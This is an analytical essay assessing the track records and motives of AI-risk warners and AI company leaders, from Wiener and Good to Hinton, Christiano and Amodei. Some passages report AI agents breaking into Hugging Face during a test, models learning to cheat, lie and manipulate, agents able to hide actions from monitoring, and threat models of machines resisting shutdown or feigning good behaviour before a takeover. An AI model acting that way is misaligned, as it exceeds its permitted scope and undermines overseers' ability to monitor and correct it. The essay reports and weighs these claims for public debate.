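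Hinton told CNN at the time that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. That is true in the narrow sense that *Stochastic Parrots* was about bias and other present harms, so nobody could have expected him to back it as a warning about extinction. But it does not really answer Whittaker, who argues that people can only raise concerns at a company if it is safe to do so, and that senior colleagues who stay silent when it punishes someone help to make it unsafe. Hinton could have defended Gebru's freedom to publish even if he thought she was wrong about which risks matter most. He also had a selfish reason to do so, since a company that gets rid of critics over bias is unlikely to welcome critics who talk about extinction.

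Outsiders have only one side of this story, because Hinton did not respond to Fast Company's request for comment or to Olson's questions. Whittaker did not know him well and can report only what she did not see. Even if her complaint is entirely fair, whom Hinton supported in 2020 has no bearing on whether computers can pool what they learn faster than people can. His character matters more when listeners have to take his word for something, but even then, a man who was slow to speak up against his employer does not seem like someone who would raise false alarms easily.

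Hinton risked little by expressing regret, as Whittaker suggests when she talks about having one's cake and eating it. Google had paid $44 million in 2013 for the company he founded with two students, and he left Google at an age when most people have already retired. Gebru and Mitchell had far more to lose. Listeners should therefore not treat his resignation as a statement made at great personal sacrifice. But that doesn't mean he stood to gain from raising alarm, and his stake in Cohere, if it mattered at all, gave him a reason to be reassuring. Whittaker suspects that rich men fear superintelligence because it would end their power. That may be true of some of them, but it is a guess about motives that nobody can test.

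Whittaker's more important criticism is of the claim itself. She says there is no evidence that AI models have a "spark of consciousness", and that people can still unplug the servers. Hinton's argument depends on systems that pursue goals and can influence people, whether or not they are conscious. An operator can also only unplug a system after noticing that something is wrong, and in July 2026 OpenAI failed to notice for days. Hinton has not helped his case by since claiming that existing systems may already be conscious. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'*, three leading consciousness researchers, Anil Seth, Ned Block and Giulio Tononi, argued in *Nature* in October 2026 that they are not. A listener can ignore Hinton's views on consciousness and still take him seriously on learning.

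Olson also found a sign that Hinton's departure did some good, even though it came late. Catherine Olsson, who worked at Anthropic, wrote that she often thought about when she would quit the company or leave AI altogether, and that she could already tell Hinton's move would influence her.

Most of these charges do not fit Bengio. O'Brien notes that he was the only one of the three Turing Award winners who never took a job with a technology giant, so he had no such employer to keep quiet about. He helped start the discussions that led to the Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI, in 2017 and 2018, and he led an international partnership's working group on responsible AI from 2020 to 2022. Critics say that he, too, now neglects present harms. Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* quotes the journalist Alex Reisner, who complained that Bengio had talked about future AIs deceiving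 their creators without mentioning the fake videos that already affect public debate. The complaint is reasonable as applied to that appearance, but it describes his career poorly. Bengio criticizes himself more harshly, writing that he was "wrong and short-sighted" to ignore for most of his career that people could use his research to do harm.

### Hinton's record as a forecaster

Jensen Huang, who heads the chip company Nvidia, says that people who predict disaster from AI have a "literally horrible" track record (Scribner 2026, *Enough predictions*). Hinton's own record of predictions is mixed.

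Hinton's greatest success was to back neural networks when few others did. For much of his career, most AI researchers preferred programs that followed explicit rules. Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*, admits that he did not grasp the power of Hinton's approach at the time and wonders whether Hinton did. In 1986 Hinton proposed a way for a network to predict the next word in a sequence, which CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* describes as the foundation of today's language models. The decisive result came in 2012, when he and two students entered a network in a contest to label photographs. Its five best guesses left out the right label for about 15% of the photographs, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. Within a few years, most AI researchers had switched to neural networks.

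It is impressive to be right against the consensus for that long, but there are two reasons not to make too much of it. Hinton's bet had no deadline, so it could only come true or remain open. Also, stubborn scientists whose unpopular ideas fail do not become famous, so the public mostly hears from those who were right, some of whom were lucky. Still, Hinton understood better than most of his colleagues what learning machines would be able to do.

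Hinton's best-known failed prediction was about radiologists, the doctors who read X-rays and other scans. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that neural networks would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years have now passed, and AI has spread to nearly every part of radiology, but there is still a shortage of radiologists, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls out tech leaders' "god complex"*. Hinton has admitted that he put too much weight on image analysis. Huang explains the outcome by distinguishing the task of reading scans from the purpose of the job, which is to diagnose disease.

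The Decoder considers the technical side of the forecast a success. That is a little generous, because a tool can be used everywhere without being better than the people who use it. But Hinton was much closer on the technology than on the jobs, as you would expect when someone who builds neural networks makes predictions about hospitals. The forecast was also bad advice, because the shortage would be worse if medical schools had followed it.

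Hinton's prediction about radiologists was too early, but he now thinks he underestimated how fast AI in general would progress. In May 2023 he revised his estimate of when AI would surpass people from 30 to 50 years or more away to between 5 and 20 years, "without much confidence". Someone who simply liked to alarm people would have made all his mistakes in the same direction. In December 2024, according to Eleftheros Typos' *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, he told BBC Radio 4 that progress had been much faster than he expected, and that most experts thought AI would probably surpass people within twenty years. Nobody can yet tell whether these estimates are right, although progress since 2023 makes the older one look worse.

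Hinton's "Chernobyl" prediction will be easier to judge because it expires at the end of 2027. According to Khaama Press' *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of Major AI Crisis by 2027*, his examples were an AI-enabled cyberattack on the power supply and a failure that disrupts the financial system for a week. People could still argue about a smaller incident, since he did not say how large a blackout would have to be to count.

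Much of what Hinton says about extinction is conditional, but headlines tend to leave out the conditions. In a *Telegraph* interview published on 19 October 2026, he said that humanity would be "toast" unless people made AI that really cares about them, as a mother cares about her child. Nobody has a reliable method of building such an AI. Two weeks later he told the *Guardian* that he was not a "doomer" and that his gut feeling was that "we're still in control", according to NDTV's *Godfather Of AI Warns Of 'Chernobyl-Like' Blackout Event Soon*. The statements are consistent, but someone who read only the first would get a very different idea of his views from someone who read only the second.

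### The 10 to 20% figure

Hinton's P(doom) has stayed at about the same number, but the period it covers has become shorter. On Radio 4 in December 2024, he gave 10 to 20% for the next thirty years. On 9 September 2026, the BBC's *Newsnight* asked him whether there was more than a 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade. He said that "nobody knows how to estimate it" but that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'*.

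If the risk were the same every year, 10% in ten years would be about 1.05% a year, compared with 0.35 to 0.74% for the older figure. On that assumption, his estimate of the yearly risk has risen by a factor of 1.4 to 3. The two figures could also be consistent, if he thinks most of the thirty-year risk falls in the first decade. He has not said which he means, and pressing him would probably be a mistake. He appeared on CNN's *The Lead with Jake Tapper* (2026) in August 2026, and Scribner reports that he told CNN that estimates like his are a "wild guess", because there is not enough evidence to calculate a precise probability.

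Huang attacked Hinton's estimate in September, when Ezra Klein asked him about it on a *New York Times* podcast. Scribner gives the estimate as a 10 to 20% chance that AI causes societal collapse, which is a different event from extinction. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," Huang said. He called such predictions hurtful because they could frighten young people away from college. Dina (2026), in *'Don't ship the product'*, adds that he called Hinton's warnings irresponsible and used the radiologists as evidence.

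Huang is right that Hinton's 10% is unscientific. Like Christiano's 15%, it isn't based on a record of earlier cases, and Hinton has not published a model that derives it from stated assumptions. Huang's worry about young people is also plausible, though he offers no evidence that what he fears is happening. The advice about radiologists is a better example of that danger than anything Hinton has said about extinction.

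Huang goes wrong when he replaces Hinton's 10% with a number of his own. He told CBS News that there was a "0 per cent chance" of the world ending in 2030, according to Hindustan Times' *'0 per cent chance'*. This has no more science behind it than Hinton's figure, and it is a much bolder claim, because no evidence could change the mind of someone who really puts a probability at zero. Hinton made much the same reply on CNN, saying that Huang's confidence was misplaced because nobody can accurately calculate the risks of a technology that has never existed before, according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026). In NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet*, Hinton also points out that Huang has "a large financial interest" in AI not slowing down, because he wants to sell more chips. That is a reason to discount Huang's reassurance, but it doesn't support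 the 10%.

Hinton says he gives numbers to show that he considers the risk serious. Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a 'Corrupt, Senile Felon'* quotes a comparison he made in a *Guardian* interview in October 2026. If you heard that a bus had a 10% chance of crashing, he said, you would not get on. The comparison explains why 10% is a lot, but it doesn't help establish whether 10% is right. Bus companies have records of past crashes to estimate from, and Hinton has no equivalent. His figure is best read as "far too likely to ignore", not as an estimate precise enough for calculations that depend on the difference between 10 and 20%.

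Bengio's essay offers a better way to think about such numbers, using a 1939 discussion between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard about whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi put the chance at 10% and thought the conservative response was to play it down, while Szilard thought it was to assume a chain reaction would happen and take precautions. Bengio argues that scientists should avoid claims they cannot support, but that decision-makers must sometimes act before the evidence is in. Huang judges Hinton by the standard for scientific claims, although Hinton is mostly trying to meet the standard for decisions.

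Huang and Hinton are closer on what to do than the gap between 0 and 10% suggests. Dina reports that Huang told Klein that if the laboratories have no way to contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". Huang also supported outside safety auditors, which is close to Hinton's request for independent evaluators.

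## Do those who warned early deserve more credit?

When Hinton argued in 2023 that a robot might seek power because power helps with almost any task, he was repeating an argument that Bostrom and other specialists had made for years. He added his opinion, as someone who had helped build the technology, that machines would soon be clever enough for the argument to matter. The early warners were fairly good at describing how a machine might go wrong but much worse at predicting when it would happen and what kind of machine it would be, so their descriptions and their predictions should be credited separately.

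### Wiener on machines too fast to stop

Wiener's 1960 argument assumes only that machines are faster than people, not that they are more intelligent. Wiener granted that people might in principle understand anything they build, but the understanding could come long after the machine had finished its task, just as a driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall before he can brake. An off switch is not enough, because somebody has to know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because he cannot feel his body's position.

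He also worried about what people would tell such machines to do. A bottle factory owner who programmed one for maximum output might be bankrupted by unsold bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. A machine that learned to fight a nuclear war would have to practise on war games, because fighting enough real wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart".

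The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 fits this description well. OpenAI's agents were trying to do well in a hacking test, and they broke into a real company because they thought it might "have some information", as Christiano put it in a lecture quoted in Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026). OpenAI had the power to stop them but did not know what they were doing. But Wiener most feared actions that nobody could reverse, and Hugging Face survived.

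Wiener's comparisons to the sorcerer's apprentice and the monkey's paw have held up less well. He chose those stories because the magic in them carries out requests literally. Today's chatbots are not very literal. If you ask one to run a bottle factory, it will probably ask how many bottles you can sell. The problem Wiener foresaw has appeared mainly in training, where engineers use a score as a substitute for what they really want.

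Wiener's forecasts about factories failed. When cybernetics was still new, he told a reporter that robot factories would take "10 or 20 years to come into their own", according to an old news story quoted on the blog Afflictor. He wrote in *The Human Use of Human Beings* that he expected an "abrupt and final cessation" of demand for purely repetitive factory labour. Yet American factories employed more people in 1979 than ever before. He was more careful about chess, declining to make a prediction because he was no expert. Some of his friends expected a machine to play at master level within 10 to 25 years, and a machine called Belle earned a master's rating in 1983, near the end of their range.

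Wiener also claimed that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. His example was clever Greek slaves, who he thought must often have dominated their Roman masters. If he was right, no amount of care in choosing a machine's purpose will be enough. Nobody has yet built a machine intelligent enough to test this claim.

### Good on the intelligence explosion

Good is famous for the idea of an intelligence explosion, but he also described the machine that would start it. He expected this machine to contain a vast artificial neural network and to learn from positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does. It would need to handle ordinary language very easily, and people would ask it to translate and perhaps to write poetry at high speed. For 1965, this is a good sketch of a chatbot. But some of the engineering was wrong. Good thought the artificial neurons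 might communicate through tiny radio transmitters, and he based much of the design on a theory of brain cells that today's engineers do not use.

He also said it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, according to Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous online list of failed predictions. Nobody did, but one miss at those odds is only modest evidence against his judgement. It favours a sceptic who had put the chance at 10% over him by a factor of about 1.8.

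Whether an intelligence explosion will happen is still an open question. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) says the existing evidence is very uncertain but makes an argument similar to Good's. Once AI does all the research on AI, he says, each improvement might speed up the next by enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power. In that case, he thinks six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since researchers invented the design behind today's language models.

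Good's argument for an intelligence explosion now usually comes with advice to slow down, but Good wanted people to build the machine early. He suggested valuing it at a "megakeynes", a million times what the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth to the world, but added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine might do harm instead of good. So one can accept his argument for the explosion and still not know whether to build the machine quickly.

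### Bostrom, Russell and Yudkowsky on goals

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of this century, or by about 2033. He estimated that the brain performs between 10^14 and 10^17 operations a second, and expected supercomputers to reach the higher figure between 2015 and 2024. The American supercomputer Summit passed that figure in 2018.

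Bostrom did less well on software. Engineers train neural networks by backpropagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. Bostrom wrote that this worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well", and he looked to methods closer to the brain's. He also pointed out that backpropagation needs the right answer for every output, which is seldom available in real life. Training a model to predict the next word avoids this problem, because any text already contains the answers. Engineers now use backpropagation to train all the leading language models. Hinton, who warned late, has the better record on this question, since he helped to popularise backpropagation in 1986 and was right about what neural networks could do.

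Bostrom later argued in *Superintelligence* that a machine with almost any goal, even just making paperclips, would have reason to gather resources and resist being switched off. It might also behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending. In 2014, Russell made the related point that if someone tells a machine to maximise something and leaves out other things they care about, the machine will often push those other things to extremes.

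OpenAI researchers came across a harmless example in 2016 when they trained a program to play a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets repeatedly, and it outscored human players without finishing the race. Ten years later the examples are more worrying. 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) introduces three lectures that Christiano gave in Toronto in November 2026. According to its summary, he thinks current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them, and that when developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

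That bears out the warning about badly specified goals and gives some support to the one about pretending. The rest of Bostrom's argument is unproven. According to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that urges people to work on AI risk, the agents that attacked Hugging Face differed from a takeover attempt mainly in that they did not see humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. Those are very big differences, and nobody knows whether they will remain in more capable systems.

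Yudkowsky's record is the most mixed of the group. In his 2008 essay *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, he argued that an AI could kill people without hating them, because it might have another use for their atoms. He also told a story about an army neural network that seemed to recognise camouflaged tanks but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because all the tank photographs were taken on cloudy days. The story may be a legend, but networks that pass their makers' tests for the wrong reasons are now a familiar problem.

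His forecasts were poor. In about 2001 his institute planned to build a superhuman AI itself between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. It rejected the idea that general intelligence would appear if people just added data and computing power, which is roughly how companies have made most of their progress since. In 2008 he still thought one small team with the right insight might suddenly leap ahead of everyone else. Instead, several rich companies have advanced more or less together, using enormous amounts of hardware.

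None of this has made him cautious. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) describes his recent book with Nate Soares, which claims that everyone will die if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Someone who was wrong about the methods should not be that certain about their consequences.

### What *Stochastic Parrots* got right

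Gebru, Mitchell and their co-authors had the easiest kind of forecast to make, because they were predicting more of the harms that existing systems had already started to cause. They warned in 2021 that language models use a lot of energy and pick up racial and gender bias from training text too plentiful for anyone to inspect. They also warned that readers would mistake fluent text for understanding, and that propagandists could produce it cheaply. These are now common complaints, and this warning has the fewest outright misses of all the early ones.

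The weak part of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* is its title, which describes a language model as a system that strings together likely sequences of words without any reference to meaning. Many readers took this as a prediction that such systems would never do serious intellectual work, and that prediction has failed. In Toronto, Christiano cited a test made up of freelance jobs that take a person about 10 hours. He said AI systems now completed about 40% of them acceptably, up from fewer than 2% a year earlier, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he has also pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that systems from OpenAI and Anthropic produced in about a month. Neither the jobs nor the theorems can settle whether the systems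 understand any of this work.

### Stopped clocks and lucky guesses

Critics compare people who have warned about AI for decades to a stopped clock, which is right twice a day but can't be used to tell the time. They argue that if these people never stop warning, something will eventually go wrong and they will claim to have seen it coming.

The stopped-clock objection is a good one against anyone who wants credit merely for having been worried, and it is the reason to count failed predictions, such as Good's for the twentieth century and Yudkowsky's for 2010. It works less well against people who revise their estimates when the evidence changes. It also doesn't quite fit warnings of extinction, because none of those has come true. The successful predictions so far all concern smaller events along the way.

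The selection problem is harder to deal with. Thousands of people have made predictions about computers since 1950, and people today mostly read the ones that now look good, and the best pages of those. *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed AI risk, remarks on how closely Wiener matches the forum's own themes and quotes the war game and the sorcerer's apprentice. Wiener's robot factories have not attracted the same attention.

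A warning that describes a specific mechanism is much less likely to come true by luck than one that expresses a general sense of dread. Suppose 100 people each publish a vague warning that has a 1 in 4 chance of coming true by accident. About 25 of them will seem to have foreseen what happened. Now suppose each warning has four independent details, each with the same 1 in 4 chance. Any one writer has a 1 in 256 chance of getting all four right by accident, and the chance that at least one of the 100 does so is about 32%.

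These numbers are invented, but they show that the reply is good though not decisive. Wiener's warning has about four details: the machine learns, it pursues a score that differs from what people want, it acts faster than they can follow, and its designers no longer understand how it reaches its decisions. These details are not fully independent, since a machine that learns for itself is likely to be hard to understand. But he gave reasons for all of them that still make sense, which would be unusual for a lucky guess.

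The early warners deserve credit for predicting that people would struggle to give learning machines the right goals and to supervise them. They deserve little credit for the dates they predicted, and none for speaking first. The argument that AI could cause human extinction depends on further steps that no event has tested.

### Why few people listened

At the time, Good found it curious that people so seldom discussed the last invention outside science fiction, and he admitted that his remarks might seem fanciful. John Markoff wrote in a *New York Times* article reposted by Beyond THC that computers and robots were "still largely the stuff of science fiction" in 1949. For most people, that had not changed much by the 1960s. B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains by the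 usual method. Good thought this showed that very intelligent people could miss the point. He replied that if someone could build such a machine at all, one far more intelligent than any person would probably cost only about twice as much.

People also had a respectable reason for not listening, since no AI system yet looked dangerous. Even Bengio, who read the argument in draft in 2019, could not feel threatened by the systems in his own laboratory. The later specialists were also at a disadvantage because they were outsiders. Bostrom was a philosopher who published his forecast in a journal of futures studies, and Yudkowsky had no degree. Researchers who built neural networks had little professional reason to read either of them, and could correctly point out that neither had built one. Being ignored does not make the warnings more credible in hindsight, because people also ignored a great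 many writers who were wrong.

Gebru and Mitchell had none of these disadvantages. They led Google's AI ethics team and worked on systems that anyone at the company could examine. In late 2020 Google asked Gebru to withdraw *Stochastic Parrots* or remove the names of Google employees from it. She set conditions for doing so and said that if Google didn't meet them, she would agree on a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately, but Gebru says she was fired. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. She had been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

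The paper came out in March 2021. Bloomberg Opinion's *Worried AI scientists must sound alarms before it's too late* (2023), a reprint of Olson's column, says that Google fired both women after they had released it. The firings came first, but the column is broadly right to connect them to the paper. Other employees could easily see the risks of criticising the company. Whittaker told Olson that she had spent thousands of dollars on lawyers in 2018 after helping to organise a walkout at Google, and that going up against the company was "really, really scary".

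Gebru evidently knew when she set her conditions that she might lose her job, which is a good sign that she meant what she said. Her willingness to take that risk is not much evidence about how much energy a language model uses or how biased it is, which other researchers can measure for themselves. The dismissals probably increased the paper's fame more than its credibility.

### From Christiano to Hinton

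Christiano has worked on AI safety for more than a decade, but until 2026 few people outside the field had heard of him. On 9 November Hinton introduced him to an audience in Toronto, and Christiano told them there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and anyone who tried to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as helpless as one person against the American military.

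He has given several numbers, for different events and periods. The first in the table comes from a summary on Longterm Wiki.

| Date | Event | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI takeover, no deadline | 22% |
| 9 September 2026 | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control within one year | 4% |
| 9 September 2026 | The same within three years | 15% |
| 9 November 2026 | AI takeover if companies build AI as fast as they can | "Something like a coin flip" |
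| 16 November 2026 | AI takeover within one year | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |

Constantin's headline gives the last of these as "about 10%", which suggests that his one-year estimate more than doubled in ten weeks. It may have, but we can't tell that from his words. His September figure of 4% was already more like 10% than 1% in terms of ratios, since 4% is four times 1%, while 10% is only two and a half times 4%.

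He clearly changed his mind about the pace of progress. According to Infobae, he put the chance of a sustained acceleration at about two thirds, up from 50% two months before the lectures, though he had little confidence in the data. His reasons included the freelance jobs and the mathematics. He also said that three METR researchers had spent weeks at Anthropic looking at private data and had reached a similar conclusion, but could not publish the results. Outsiders can check the first two reasons but have to take his word for the third.

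Someone who repeats the same warning regardless of the evidence would not behave like this. But Christiano's main forecast will be almost as hard to score as the older ones. If he puts the risk for the coming year at 10% and nothing happens, he will have given that outcome a 90% chance, and his score will be only slightly worse than that of someone who gave it 100%. He says he has no model behind the numbers and that they are his subjective opinion. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and author who expects AI to make cyberattacks and biological weapons more dangerous, sees no credible way for it to cause human extinction soon, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*.

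Two days after the first lecture, Hinton said he had been telling people that machines might become smarter than us within 10 years, and that he was used to being the one who scared others. But he had heard Christiano say, as he understood it, that "this stuff might happen in the next 18 months", which he called "terrifying", according to Freedom Bunker. He said he would tell the government leaders he was due to meet in Dublin that Friday and see how they reacted.

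Hinton was passing on someone else's forecast. The claim that Christiano had "convinced him" comes from a post on X that Freedom Bunker reproduces. It is unclear what was supposed to happen in 18 months. In September, Christiano had given that figure as OpenAI's prediction of when AI might be able to do all AI research, while his own guess was anything from several months to several years. Hinton's "this stuff" seems to mean machines smarter than people, which would come later. La Nouvelle Tribune (2026) presented his remark as a warning of an AI takeover, which is a third event. At each step the claim became more alarming and less uncertain, though nobody had set out to exaggerate.

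Someone who has already heard Christiano's forecast should not become much more worried on hearing it from Hinton, who got it from lectures he hosts. Hinton's alarm adds a little, because he would probably have noticed a bad mistake in the part about how machines learn. His main advantage was access to the leaders at the Dublin summit, which had invited him and not Christiano. If Hinton did repeat the 18-month figure there, the leaders would have done well to ask exactly what was predicted to happen by then and who had worked it out.

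## What is a warning worth from someone who works for an AI company?

The companies that sell the newest AI systems also hold most of the evidence about them. In Toronto, Christiano had to cite data that METR researchers had seen at Anthropic but could not publish. Outsiders who want to know how dangerous these systems are must therefore rely partly on people who earn their living from them.

A warning from the head of an AI company may be a statement against interest, since it can frighten customers and bring on regulation. Or it may serve the company by making its product sound powerful or by leading to rules that burden its rivals more. A leader can also sincerely believe a warning and still profit from it.

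### Warnings as advertising

A company's warning that AI is dangerous can also advertise its product, because a program that could take over the internet could presumably also do a great deal of office work. In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts about its product but turns the promised benefits into dangers. He was complaining about academics and journalists, but other people now make a similar complaint about company leaders. Quartz wrote that a long essay of warnings by Amodei in January 2026 also read as a "positioning statement". The essay uses a phrase that would also suit an advertisement, "country of geniuses in a datacenter", 12 times.

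A safety measure can evidently work as an advertisement whether or not anyone planned it. Investors seem to have read another of Amodei's essays this way on 30 November. In it he explained that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own for security reasons, and that its AI model Claude had sped up the work. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic's own shares, which had been publicly traded for eleven days, rose about 7% that morning. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post that reports this figure, points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day anyway.

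The argument that these warnings are advertising was stronger when it was doubtful that AI could do what they described. By the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and a warning about something AI can actually do is worth hearing even if it helps sell the product.

### Rules that burden rivals

Andrew Ng, who founded Google's deep-learning team, said in October 2023 that some large technology companies were stirring up fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and change. That same month, LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation to benefit their own companies. Neither critic was neutral, since LeCun worked for Meta, which was giving its models away, and Ng invests in AI start-ups.

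Amodei's essay of 30 November revived the charge. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who argues that regulating companies with large legal teams lets them write the rules and keep everyone else out. He adds that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* had already accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory monopolies", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

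The details of Amodei's proposal allow a fairer test. He wants a federal law that requires risk assessments, outside audits and independent evaluators inside each company. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and officials could block training or release. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares in November, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), so audits would be a smaller expense for it than for a newcomer trying to catch up. A company that gives its models away could not take them back if an official objected later.

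But the rules would apply only to companies with models at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt. The waiting period would most hurt companies whose AI already speeds up their research, and Anthropic says it is one of them (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws and thinks a company that obeys the rules should still be liable if it is careless, Mynavi News reports. A company that wanted only to shut out rivals would be unlikely to ask for either.

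The risk of regulatory capture is a good reason to read the rules closely. It is very little evidence about whether the danger is real, because an established company can profit from a rule that people need anyway.

### What a cynic would not do

The best way to tell whether a leader's warning is sincere or cynical is to look for a sacrifice that the leader accepts and a cynic would avoid. The sacrifice is most informative when outsiders can check it and the company has no other good reason to make it.

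Critics often point out that the companies keep releasing models. The usual reply is that no company can stop alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gains customers by racing, whatever the others do, so all of them race, even if all would prefer that everyone slowed down. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* calls the situation a trap rather than hypocrisy, because a company that stops loses its lead to whichever competitor worries least about the risks.

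The comparison is imperfect because in the textbook puzzle the winner lives to enjoy the prize. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone, himself included, has a good reason to race only if he believes that others would build it anyway and would be less careful. Amodei believes something like this. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he founded Anthropic on the theory that a careful company could lower the risk from the whole industry. That theory may be right, but it is also very convenient for anyone who wants to build AI.

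Leaders who mean their warnings may still race to release models, so a new release is weak evidence about what they believe. To use invented numbers, suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a leader means his warnings. If the leader means them, there is an 80% chance that he releases a finished model on time and a 20% chance that he holds it back for months. If he doesn't, the chances are 96% and 4%. A release on time should lower the listener's estimate to about 45%, while a long delay should raise it to about 83%. A few expensive delays can therefore outweigh many ordinary releases.

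### Anthropic's promises and delays

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under its new policy, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A promise to pause is easy to make before a company has to keep it, so this was a bad sign for all such promises.

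Yet Anthropic also held back its Mythos model from February to June. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the delay had probably used up "a significant chunk" of the company's lead of several months. Anthropic still followed the practice, at least in this case, although it had given up the promise. Outsiders can see roughly when a model comes out, but the size of the lead is Amodei's own estimate.

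In June, Anthropic said that AI laboratories, including itself, should be ready to slow down together, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*. It added that a pause by one laboratory alone would achieve much less, according to a summary from Fudan University. A company that offers to slow down only if the others do gives up nothing unless they agree.

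On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI now helps to build the next AI. He also feared that in 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That period ends in September 2027, but if no takeover has happened by then, it will be hard to tell whether a swarm could have managed one.

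Amodei proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with other governments, including authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first. He wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is a sensible argument for coordination, but it makes the essay poor evidence that Anthropic would give up commercial advantage for safety. The company had already submitted a confidential draft of its plan to sell shares, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, and it released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay.

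The evaluators are the easiest for outsiders to check. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by 15 October six METR employees had Anthropic computers, office space and about as much access as the company's own risk assessors. The METR employees cannot see customer data or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction.

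Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought much more control over what reviewers could publish, and they still choose the reviewers. The blogger thezvi complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has delivered the full access it promised. Even so, a company that exaggerated the danger, or its own care in handling it, would take a risk by letting outside reviewers in. METR and Redwood Research have already published unflattering findings about OpenAI. One was a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

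Anthropic's next sacrifice is harder to judge. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), he called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security, on top of dozens who had already moved. After training a model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model for research on making later ones more capable.

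Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one. The company had also mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, so the news was partly old. But a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal trouble, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something. A better objection is that one aim of the delay was to protect the model's weights from theft, which any company would want to do, even one that dismissed the risk of extinction. Smaller research projects also continued and will make up for some of the lost time.

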